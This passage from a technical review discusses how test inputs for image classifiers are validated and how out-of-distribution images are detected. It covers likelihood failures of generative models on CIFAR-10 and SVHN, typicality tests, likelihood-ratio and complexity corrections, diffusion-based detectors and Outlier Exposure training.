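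On SVHN, the main cause was the black-and-white outlines from DeepJanus. On ImageNet, the validators had the opposite problem and accepted every image. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns edges and textures that it can combine into almost anything, including some Sinvad images that people saw as a meaningless jumble. DAIV also struggled because its second dataset, photographs of celebrities' faces, shares many of these features with ImageNet.

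The 42% that Dola and colleagues reported is better understood as the share of tests that fitted the training data poorly than as the share that were meaningless. In the later study, their validator rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's and DLFuzz's MNIST images, but people rejected only 19% of DeepXplore's and none of DLFuzz's.

The human judgments also have limits. All the seeds showed the digit 5 or a pizza, so the results may not hold for other classes. Discarding images on which the judges disagreed removed between 24% and 32% of each tool's SVHN images, and these were probably the hardest to judge.

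### Valid images with the wrong label

People judged 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The rest were readable house numbers that showed another digit, so only about 8% of Sinvad's apparent failures on SVHN were real.

The generator starts with a 5 and changes its latent vector until the classifier's prediction changes. The result may be a 5 that the classifier misclassifies, or it may be a 6, in which case the classifier's answer of "6" is correct and the oracle's label is wrong. A density model cannot distinguish these cases because it estimates how typical an image is of the training set, and a clear 6 is as typical as a clear 5.

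Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not restrict the generative model's internal values to the range seen in training. The SVHN results fit this explanation, since Feature Perturbations kept 46% of labels and Sinvad kept 9%. On MNIST, however, Feature Perturbations kept slightly fewer labels than Sinvad. Restricting the range may prevent nonsense images but still allow one digit to change into another.

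Images with small pixel changes usually kept their labels on MNIST and ImageNet, but only half of the images DLFuzz generated from SVHN kept theirs. SVHN photographs are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so a little noise may make people name a different digit.

### Coverage and faults on natural images

In *DeepXplore*, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of a network's code but never activated more than 34% of its neurons. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish between test sets that have the same code coverage, but the set with higher neuron coverage won't necessarily find more faults.

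Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested this on natural images, using four datasets and five networks. They counted each group of similar errors as one fault, and found no correlation between coverage and either the number of faults in a test set or the variety of its images.

A measure called *geometric diversity* did correlate with faults. It uses a separate, pretrained network to describe each image as a list of features. If $V_S$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature lists of the images in a test set $S$, then

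$$G(S) = \det\!\left(V_S V_S^{\top}\right)$$

The diversity score is the squared volume of the shape that the images' feature vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. The tester can calculate the score without running the network under test. However, the fault groups also depend on image features, which may favour a feature-based score over coverage.

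Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when test sets included adversarial examples, but not when they contained only natural inputs. However, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no clear positive correlation between five coverage measures and the share of adversarial inputs in a test set. A sixth measure had a correlation of −0.54 with that share across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each.

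In some models, coverage may still reflect how varied a test set is. In *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), coverage generally rose as test sets of a fixed size became more diverse, most consistently for criteria based on unusually high or low activity. This result concerns the variety of the tests, not the faults they find. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* also objects to judging coverage criteria by whether they rise with diversity, because a diverse test set could concentrate on corner cases and leave most ordinary behaviour untested.

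### Newer image generators

Better generative models might avoid some of the problems that Riccio and Tonella found. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds: VAEs; *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones; and *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

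All three used the same search. It keeps a population of latent vectors, alters and recombines them, and favours those that reduce the gap between the classifier's probability for the correct class and its highest probability for any other. The search stops at the first image the classifier misclassifies. Then 364 people judged the images. The table shows how many valid failures with the right label each model produced from 100 attempted seeds, using the larger of two mutation sizes.

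| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model did much better on photographs of objects and worse on digits. It had an advantage on the photographs because it had already learned from a large collection of other images before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each task, whereas they trained the VAEs and GANs only on the classifier's own dataset. The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to produce a CIFAR-10 image, while the GAN took about 2 milliseconds.

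Even the diffusion model often changed the label. Of its valid teddy-bear images, 44% no longer showed a teddy bear, compared with 14% for pizza. This may be partly because the search stops at the first error, which tends to be near a boundary between classes, where people may also see something different.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, a generator meant to control the changes more closely. For each test, HyNeA trains a new small add-on to a diffusion model, with an objective that rewards a chosen error and penalises differences from the starting image. People judged that 79% of its ImageNet images kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, which searches a diffusion model's latent vectors, and 29% for Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of a GAN. The difference between HyNeA and Mimicry is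 large, but it comes from only 20 usable survey responses and 20 images per tool. GIFTbench's figure comes from only four images.

A simpler method is to keep the latent vectors near the centre of their distribution. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this for a GAN by replacing each vector $w$ with

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w-\bar{w})$$

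where $\bar{w}$ is the average vector and $\psi$ is at most 1. Smaller values of $\psi$ give more typical images. Every image had already passed an automatic screening based on the classifier's confidence and on image similarity. On MNIST, people accepted only 11 of 25 such images without the adjustment and 20 of 25 with $\psi = 0.6$. The images also became less varied, with an average perceptual distance of 0.15 between them instead of 0.19. Staying closer to typical training images thus made the tests more readable but explored less of what the classifier might meet.

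The choice of images for human inspection can greatly affect the results. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits existing images with a diffusion model, reports that only one of 300 randomly chosen images no longer matched its label. Among images that the classifier had misclassified, however, people considered only 82.7% valid. Testers act on the misclassified images, which are likely to include a disproportionate share of the generator's mistakes, because an image that no longer matches its label will usually look like a classifier error. A low error rate over all generated images can therefore be misleading. The choice of judges also matters. For *RBT4DNN* (2025), which generates test images from written requirements, the paper's co-authors assessed the samples.

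### Validators that use the original image

A VAE validator takes only the altered image as input, so it can't compare that image with the seed. Many coverage-guided tools use a simpler check. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), they keep an altered image only if its distance from the seed is below a limit. Riccio and Tonella recommend applying such a limit to the total change, since several small changes can add up to an unreadable image.

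HiL-TV, the validator in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combines 13 measures, most of which compare an altered image directly with its original. A classifier trained on human-labelled examples uses the combined measures to predict whether the change is valid. A person labels any image the classifier is not confident about, and the classifier is retrained with that label added to its examples.

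The researchers tested it on 6,493 photographs of power-grid equipment that a diffusion model had edited to add rain, fog or snow. Two trained labellers looked for distortions and invented objects, and company experts then checked whether defects such as cracked insulators were still visible. Only 54% of the edited images were valid. The second dataset contained 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images. An image counted as valid if people still gave it the same answer, "car" or "not car", after seeing it for at most a fifth of a second, and 81% were valid. Both definitions require an image to keep its original label, which the VAE validators do not check.

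With equal amounts of human labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy. Using several measures instead of VAE error alone improved accuracy by 15% on average, and asking people about uncertain cases added another 7.5%. However, high accuracy requires substantial human labelling. To reach 96%, people had to label about a fifth of the power-grid images and nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images. To reach 99%, they had to label 43% of the power-grid images and 82% of the CIFAR-10 images.

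## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Dola and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of their study of test validators because density models trained on it can give higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. A density model learns the probability distribution of its training images, and this result undermined the expectation that it would detect OOD images by giving them low density. This approach needs no classifier, which is an advantage if, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues, a classifier has no reason to learn what sets a new class apart.

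### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested a VAE, a PixelCNN (the predecessor of PixelCNN++) and Glow, which is a *normalizing flow*. A flow uses a reversible function $f$ to turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length, and training pushes these lists towards a standard normal distribution. The density of the image is then

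$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the second term, the *volume term*, accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$.

The results for Glow are in *bits per dimension*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

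| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole range of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The PixelCNN and the VAE behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same result for Glow.

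Swapping the training and test datasets gave the expected result. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, and one trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to images of clothes than to digits.

### A Gaussian with the same behaviour

A much simpler model has the same problem. Suppose the training data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each dimension, and the model is a normal distribution that fits them exactly. In one dimension, its log density is

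$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

For any data with a mean of 0, the average of $x^2$ is the variance $s^2$, so the expected log density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - s^2/2$. The last term is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for a second dataset with a variance of 0.25. The second dataset's expected log density is therefore higher by 0.375 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions, even though the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

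Swapping the datasets removes the effect. A model fitted to the narrower data has a log density that falls by $2x^2$ at distance $x$ from the centre, so the wider data score 1.5 nats per dimension lower than the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues made a similar argument for a version of Glow with a constant volume term. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assumed that $x_0$ was the average image of both datasets, which gives

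$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\right\}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a dataset's covariance matrix and $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log density, which is negative in this version of Glow. The variances in the three colour channels, summed over pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because the curvature is negative and SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, the difference is positive for practically any weights the model might learn. The researchers also checked this by making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, and the likelihood rose for both datasets.

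Pixel variance explains the direction of the likelihood gap better than its size. SVHN's total variance is about 82% of CIFAR-10's, which would produce a gap of about 0.13 bits per dimension under a Gaussian that treats every pixel as independent. The gap for Glow was more than eight times as large.

### Typical sets

In the Gaussian example, the model would almost never produce the data it gives the highest density. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1, so the distance is typically close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, and roughly 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.6 units away. The narrower dataset lies about 27.7 units from the centre, where the density is far higher but the volume is so small that samples almost never fall there.

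The *typical set* of a distribution contains the outcomes whose negative log density is close to its average value, the entropy. In the Gaussian example it is a thin shell around the centre. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that images of house numbers have a high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but fall outside its typical set. This would explain why such models never generate house numbers.

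Their test flags a batch of $M$ images if its likelihood is either too low or too high:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. They set $\epsilon$ by drawing random batches from held-out ID images, so that about 1% of ID batches would trigger a false alarm.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten. With Glow trained on SVHN, it flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 batches of two. It did much worse when the OOD likelihoods were close to the training average. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs were nearly the same, so the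 test could not separate them.

The need for batches is a practical drawback, because a classifier often has to handle one image at a time, and consecutive images may come from different sources. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies the same formula to single images ($M = 1$).

The Gaussian notion of typicality also does not fully apply to a flow's internal representation. One comparison method, which measured how far each image's $z$ lay from the shell at radius $\sqrt{3072}$, flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images. In the 2018 experiments with ordinary Glow, SVHN's density under $p_z$ was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, but the volume term raised SVHN's total likelihood.

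### Smooth images and local pixel patterns

The plain grey image in the first table had the highest likelihood, which suggests that simplicity affects likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested this with images of random noise. They averaged the pixels over blocks of increasing size, from single pixels up to the whole image, so the noise gradually became one flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step.

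They also losslessly compressed images from a dozen datasets and used the compressed size as a measure of complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so an ordinary image compressor would have ranked the images in almost the same order as the neural network.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that in a PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the black background contributed most of the likelihood, and the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. MNIST digits have more background than clothes do, so they scored higher. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) found that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the pixels of SVHN images with less error than those of CIFAR-10 images. Both findings make sense because neighbouring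 pixels in a smooth image predict the next one well, whatever the image shows.

The choice of model also has some effect. VAEs and flows usually assume that the latent variable $z$ follows a single normal distribution. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) replaced this with a mixture of distributions, which lowered the likelihood of SVHN images under a model trained on CIFAR-10.

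### Corrections to the likelihood

If smooth backgrounds inflate the likelihood, a second model could measure that effect so that it can be subtracted. Ren and colleagues trained a *background model* with the same design on noisy copies of the training data, in which they had replaced a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%. The noise destroys the shapes of objects but preserves broad statistics. Their score is the *likelihood ratio*

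$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_0$ the background model. A low value suggests an OOD input. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

The *complexity correction* of Serrà and colleagues uses an image compressor in place of the second network:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per dimension, $L(x)$ is the compressed size, and a high $S$ suggests an OOD input. Suppose, for illustration, that a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, so $S$ is −1.0. If a house number takes 2.4 and 2.8, its $S$ is −0.4. Likelihood alone would rank the house number as more normal, but $S$ correctly ranks it as more unusual, because the model's saving over the compressor is smaller for the house number than for the photograph.

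| Correction | Model | Training data | OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Likelihood ratio | LSTM | Bacterial DNA | DNA from newer classes | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Complexity | Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Complexity | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.929 |
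| Complexity | Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Complexity | PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

An AUROC of 0.083 means that in about 92% of pairs the house number looked more normal than the photograph. Both corrections reversed this.

The DNA experiment is closer to a real application. Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network for sequences, on short stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The share of the letters G and C in a sequence strongly affected its likelihood, much as the black background did for images of clothes. The likelihood ratio reduced this effect, but an AUROC of 0.755 still leaves many errors.

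The gains on CIFAR-100 were also small, probably because its photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's. Even the 0.736 for Glow overstates detection performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images. By the same measure, CIFAR-10's own held-out images had an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal.

Correcting a score that already works can also make it worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a Fashion-MNIST VAE's plain likelihood against random noise, but 0.490 after the complexity correction. The likelihood ratio has a different weakness. Someone must choose the amount of noise, and for the SVHN experiment the researchers did so using greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 as stand-in outliers.

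### Model error and the limits of any score

According to the typical-set account, house numbers could truly have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, as the models estimate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that a sample from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never be a house number, so house numbers have zero density under it and the models are wrong. They concede that this assumption is untestable.

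A model can rate unfamiliar images as more likely with little effect on the images it generates. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images and none to 10,000 others. If a model moves 1% of the probability to those 10,000, each of them gets a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each genuine image. The model would still generate genuine images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them would fall by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, so the error would be hard to detect with ordinary measures of fit.

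Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, so all heads cannot be called OOD on the basis of size and probability alone.

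Their further objection, that perfect detection is impossible if the two distributions overlap, is weaker. The two Gaussians in the worked example overlap everywhere, but their samples lie about 55 and 28 units from the centre, so a detector could separate them with a negligible error rate.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argued in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly supports the opposing view, that the failure comes from model error. They trained a PixelCNN++ to give high likelihoods to its training data and low likelihoods to chosen OOD images, and its likelihoods on ID images did not fall. Models without the problem can therefore fit the training data, but standard training does not find them.

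However, the same paper proves that, even with a better model, any score computed from a single image does no better than guessing on some outlier distributions, apart from degenerate cases. For example, if we draw samples from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and flip the sign of one coordinate whenever the two signs differ, all the points end up in two of the four quadrants. This changes the distribution, but every point is as far from the centre as before and has the same density under the original distribution. Even a perfect density model would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, and so would the single-image typicality score, which depends only on the density.

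Detectors can still be useful despite the proof, since real outliers may be nothing like the constructed ones. But the proof means that a high AUROC on SVHN is evidence only about SVHN and similar images, and that developers have to state which outliers matter to them.

### Diffusion-based detectors

Diffusion models generate better images than Glow or PixelCNN, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that even their exact likelihoods have the limitations of other likelihood-based methods. Recent detectors therefore mostly use other signals from the model.

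*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared 13 detectors on the original pairing in both directions. The table shows the AUROC for seven of them.

| Detector | Main signal | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN as OOD | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | Distance from average likelihood | 0.714 | 0.957 |
| Diffusion likelihood | Likelihood | 0.545 | 0.635 |
| Complexity correction | Likelihood and compressed size | 0.540 | 0.625 |
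| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction error | 0.944 | 0.963 |
| DiffPathV2 | Path between image and noise | 0.812 | 0.969 |
| EigenScore | Uncertainty about the clean image | 0.810 | 0.992 |
| DUO | Reconstruction error and sensitivity | 0.986 | 0.995 |

The diffusion likelihood no longer ranks most SVHN house numbers above the photographs, but it separates the two barely better than guessing. The complexity correction does not improve this result, whereas Serrà and colleagues obtained 0.950 with it on Glow, so its success seems to depend on the model or the implementation. The earlier asymmetry also persists, with 12 of the 13 detectors doing better when SVHN was the training data.

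A detector measures reconstruction error by adding noise to an image, removing it with the diffusion model, and comparing the result with the original. This can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Javid and colleagues show that, for an ideal denoiser, the average error on OOD images minus that on ID images has two parts. The first reflects the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The second reflects how hard each kind of image is to denoise in general, and is negative if the OOD images are easier. If the second part is negative enough to outweigh the first, the model reconstructs unfamiliar images better on average than familiar ones.

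DUO therefore adds a second signal. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. The researchers choose the layer whose response best separates held-out ID images from their rotated or flipped copies, which requires no OOD data. DUO then puts both signals on a common scale and takes a weighted average.

DUO's AUROC of 0.986 nearly solves the pairing that started this line of research, but DUO does much worse on some others. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, its AUROC was 0.839 for SVHN, 0.657 for CIFAR-10 and 0.544 for celebrity faces. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which estimates density from a compressed representation of each image, also reported weak results for CIFAR-100 training data, with an FPR95 of 54% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-10.

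## Training a detector on example outliers

The density models in the previous section learned only from ID data. A detector can also learn from examples of what it should reject, although nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trained a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large *auxiliary outlier set*, a collection of examples from outside its task. Berend later used this method to filter test failures. The main uncertainty is whether such a detector recognises any input unlike the ID data, or only inputs that resemble the outliers it was trained on.

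In the earlier paper *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) gave a network an extra "dustbin" class for outliers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, with the CIFAR-100 images labelled as dustbin. The network then put 95% of other CIFAR-100 images in the dustbin class. Because the test images came from the same dataset as the training outliers, this is weak evidence about other kinds of image.

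### The Outlier Exposure loss

Outlier Exposure keeps the original classes and adds a second term to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\right]$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the softmax probability for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$.

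Suppose a network with three classes gives an ID image the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The first term is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.357. The network gives an outlier the probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the second term is $(0.223 + 1.897 + 2.996)/3$, or 1.705. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total loss is 1.209. If training changes the outlier's probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the second term falls to 1.108, close to its minimum of $\ln 3$, or 1.099. The outlier's highest probability is now 0.4 instead of 0.8, so a detector that flags images whose highest probability is below 0.5 would flag the outlier and accept the ID image.

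Hendrycks and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and applied the loss to networks they had already trained in the usual way. They took auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures from the web, or from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet from which they removed the usual 1,000 classes. For text, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, averaged over eight to ten OOD datasets not used in training.

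| Training data | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | WikiText-2 | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| TREC (questions) | WikiText-2 | 0.821 | 0.993 |
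| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These averages include results on artificial noise and other far OOD inputs, which showed some of the largest gains. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.957 on random noise but only from 0.754 to 0.757 on CIFAR-10. For the Places365 classifier, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631 on 69 new scene categories. But gains on near outliers were sometimes large. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.979 on the other 800 ImageNet classes, perhaps because its auxiliary images also came from ImageNet.

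The method also partly corrected the likelihoods of density models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ model on CIFAR-10 and then penalised it unless outliers had a sufficiently lower likelihood than ID images. Its AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.158 to 0.758. Ren and colleagues later reached 0.931 with their likelihood ratio.

### Variety, realism and closeness

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the choice of auxiliary set affected detection considerably. When they made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. Images from a GAN trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary helped only slightly. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.881 with no outliers, 0.896 with the GAN's images and 0.972 with real images.

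The variety of the example outliers seemed to matter more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as detection improves, was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Cutting the Tiny Images outlier set to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference. A CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved at detection when its only outliers were CIFAR-10's ten classes.

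Using outliers closer to the ID data had mixed effects. For text, editing the auxiliary sentences to look more like the ID data improved detection substantially, because without the edits the network could tell the two sources apart by superficial cues. For images, giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection on the hardest test images but made it slightly worse on noise.

Some auxiliary sets worked despite having little in common with either the task or the test outliers. For example, exposure to natural photographs helped the SVHN classifier detect emojis. This suggests the network learned something more general than the appearance of particular outliers, though the SVHN detector was already very good without the photographs.

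### What an ideal classifier learns from the loss

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a classifier would predict if it minimised the Outlier Exposure loss perfectly. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ came from the ID data and not from the auxiliary set. With the two sources weighted as in the loss,

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

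If $c(x)$ is the highest class probability for the image, assuming it is ID, the maximum softmax probability becomes

$$s(x) = r(x)\left[c(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The score therefore depends on whether the image looks more like the ID data than like the auxiliary outliers, and on how clearly it belongs to one class. With three classes, an ID image that fits two of them equally well might have an $r$ of 0.95 and a $c$ of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.49. A new kind of object that looks more like the ID data than like the auxiliary images might have an $r$ and a $c$ of 0.9, which gives 0.84, so the detector would rank it as more normal than the ID image.

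The formula is undefined for an image that has zero density under both distributions, because $r$ is then zero divided by zero. The score for such an image depends on how the particular network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend an auxiliary distribution that covers the whole space of possible inputs, but no finite dataset can sample that space densely.

### Tests with a third dataset

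A detector that merely memorises its outliers will do well if the test outliers come from the same source. To expose this problem, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) used three datasets in each experiment. One supplied the ID data, another the outliers for fitting the detector, and a third the test outliers. For instance, a detector might learn to separate handwritten digits from clothes and then have to separate digits from printed letters.

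They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary experiments that used only two datasets each. A network trained directly to separate ID images from outliers was almost perfect in the two-dataset experiments, but its average accuracy fell to 68% (chance is 50%) when the test outliers came from a third dataset. Methods with more freedom to fit the training outliers generally lost more accuracy than methods that used them only to set a threshold.

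Shafaei and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure. They took their training outliers from one dataset at a time, which offers much less variety than 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues also kept their auxiliary and test datasets separate. The fall to 68% therefore shows that a detector can overfit to its training outliers, but it doesn't show how much a detector trained with Outlier Exposure overfits.

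Bitterwolf and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained classifiers with outliers from OpenImages, a large, varied collection of photographs, partly because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that dataset after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of OOD images wrongly accepted.

| OOD test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure |
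|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 63.7 | 3.5 | 80.8 | 1.3 |
| LSUN classrooms, resized | 50.0 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 47.9 | 9.6 | 75.5 | 47.4 |
| Tiny Images | 53.4 | 42.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4 | 54.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 |

The CIFAR-100 detector rejected almost every new image from OpenImages, but it was no better than an ordinary classifier on Tiny Images and worse on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so all three share a source and a preparation method. The network may have learned to recognise how the OpenImages photographs looked after resizing, as well as what they showed. This would also help explain the perfect result on the resized classrooms. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise argues that detectors trained on a separate outlier dataset tend to overfit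 to the covariate shift between it and the in-distribution dataset.

Still, training on example outliers from OpenImages greatly reduced errors on SVHN, which contains very different pictures. The detectors therefore learned more than what one dataset looks like, though they fell far short of a general ability to recognise new classes.

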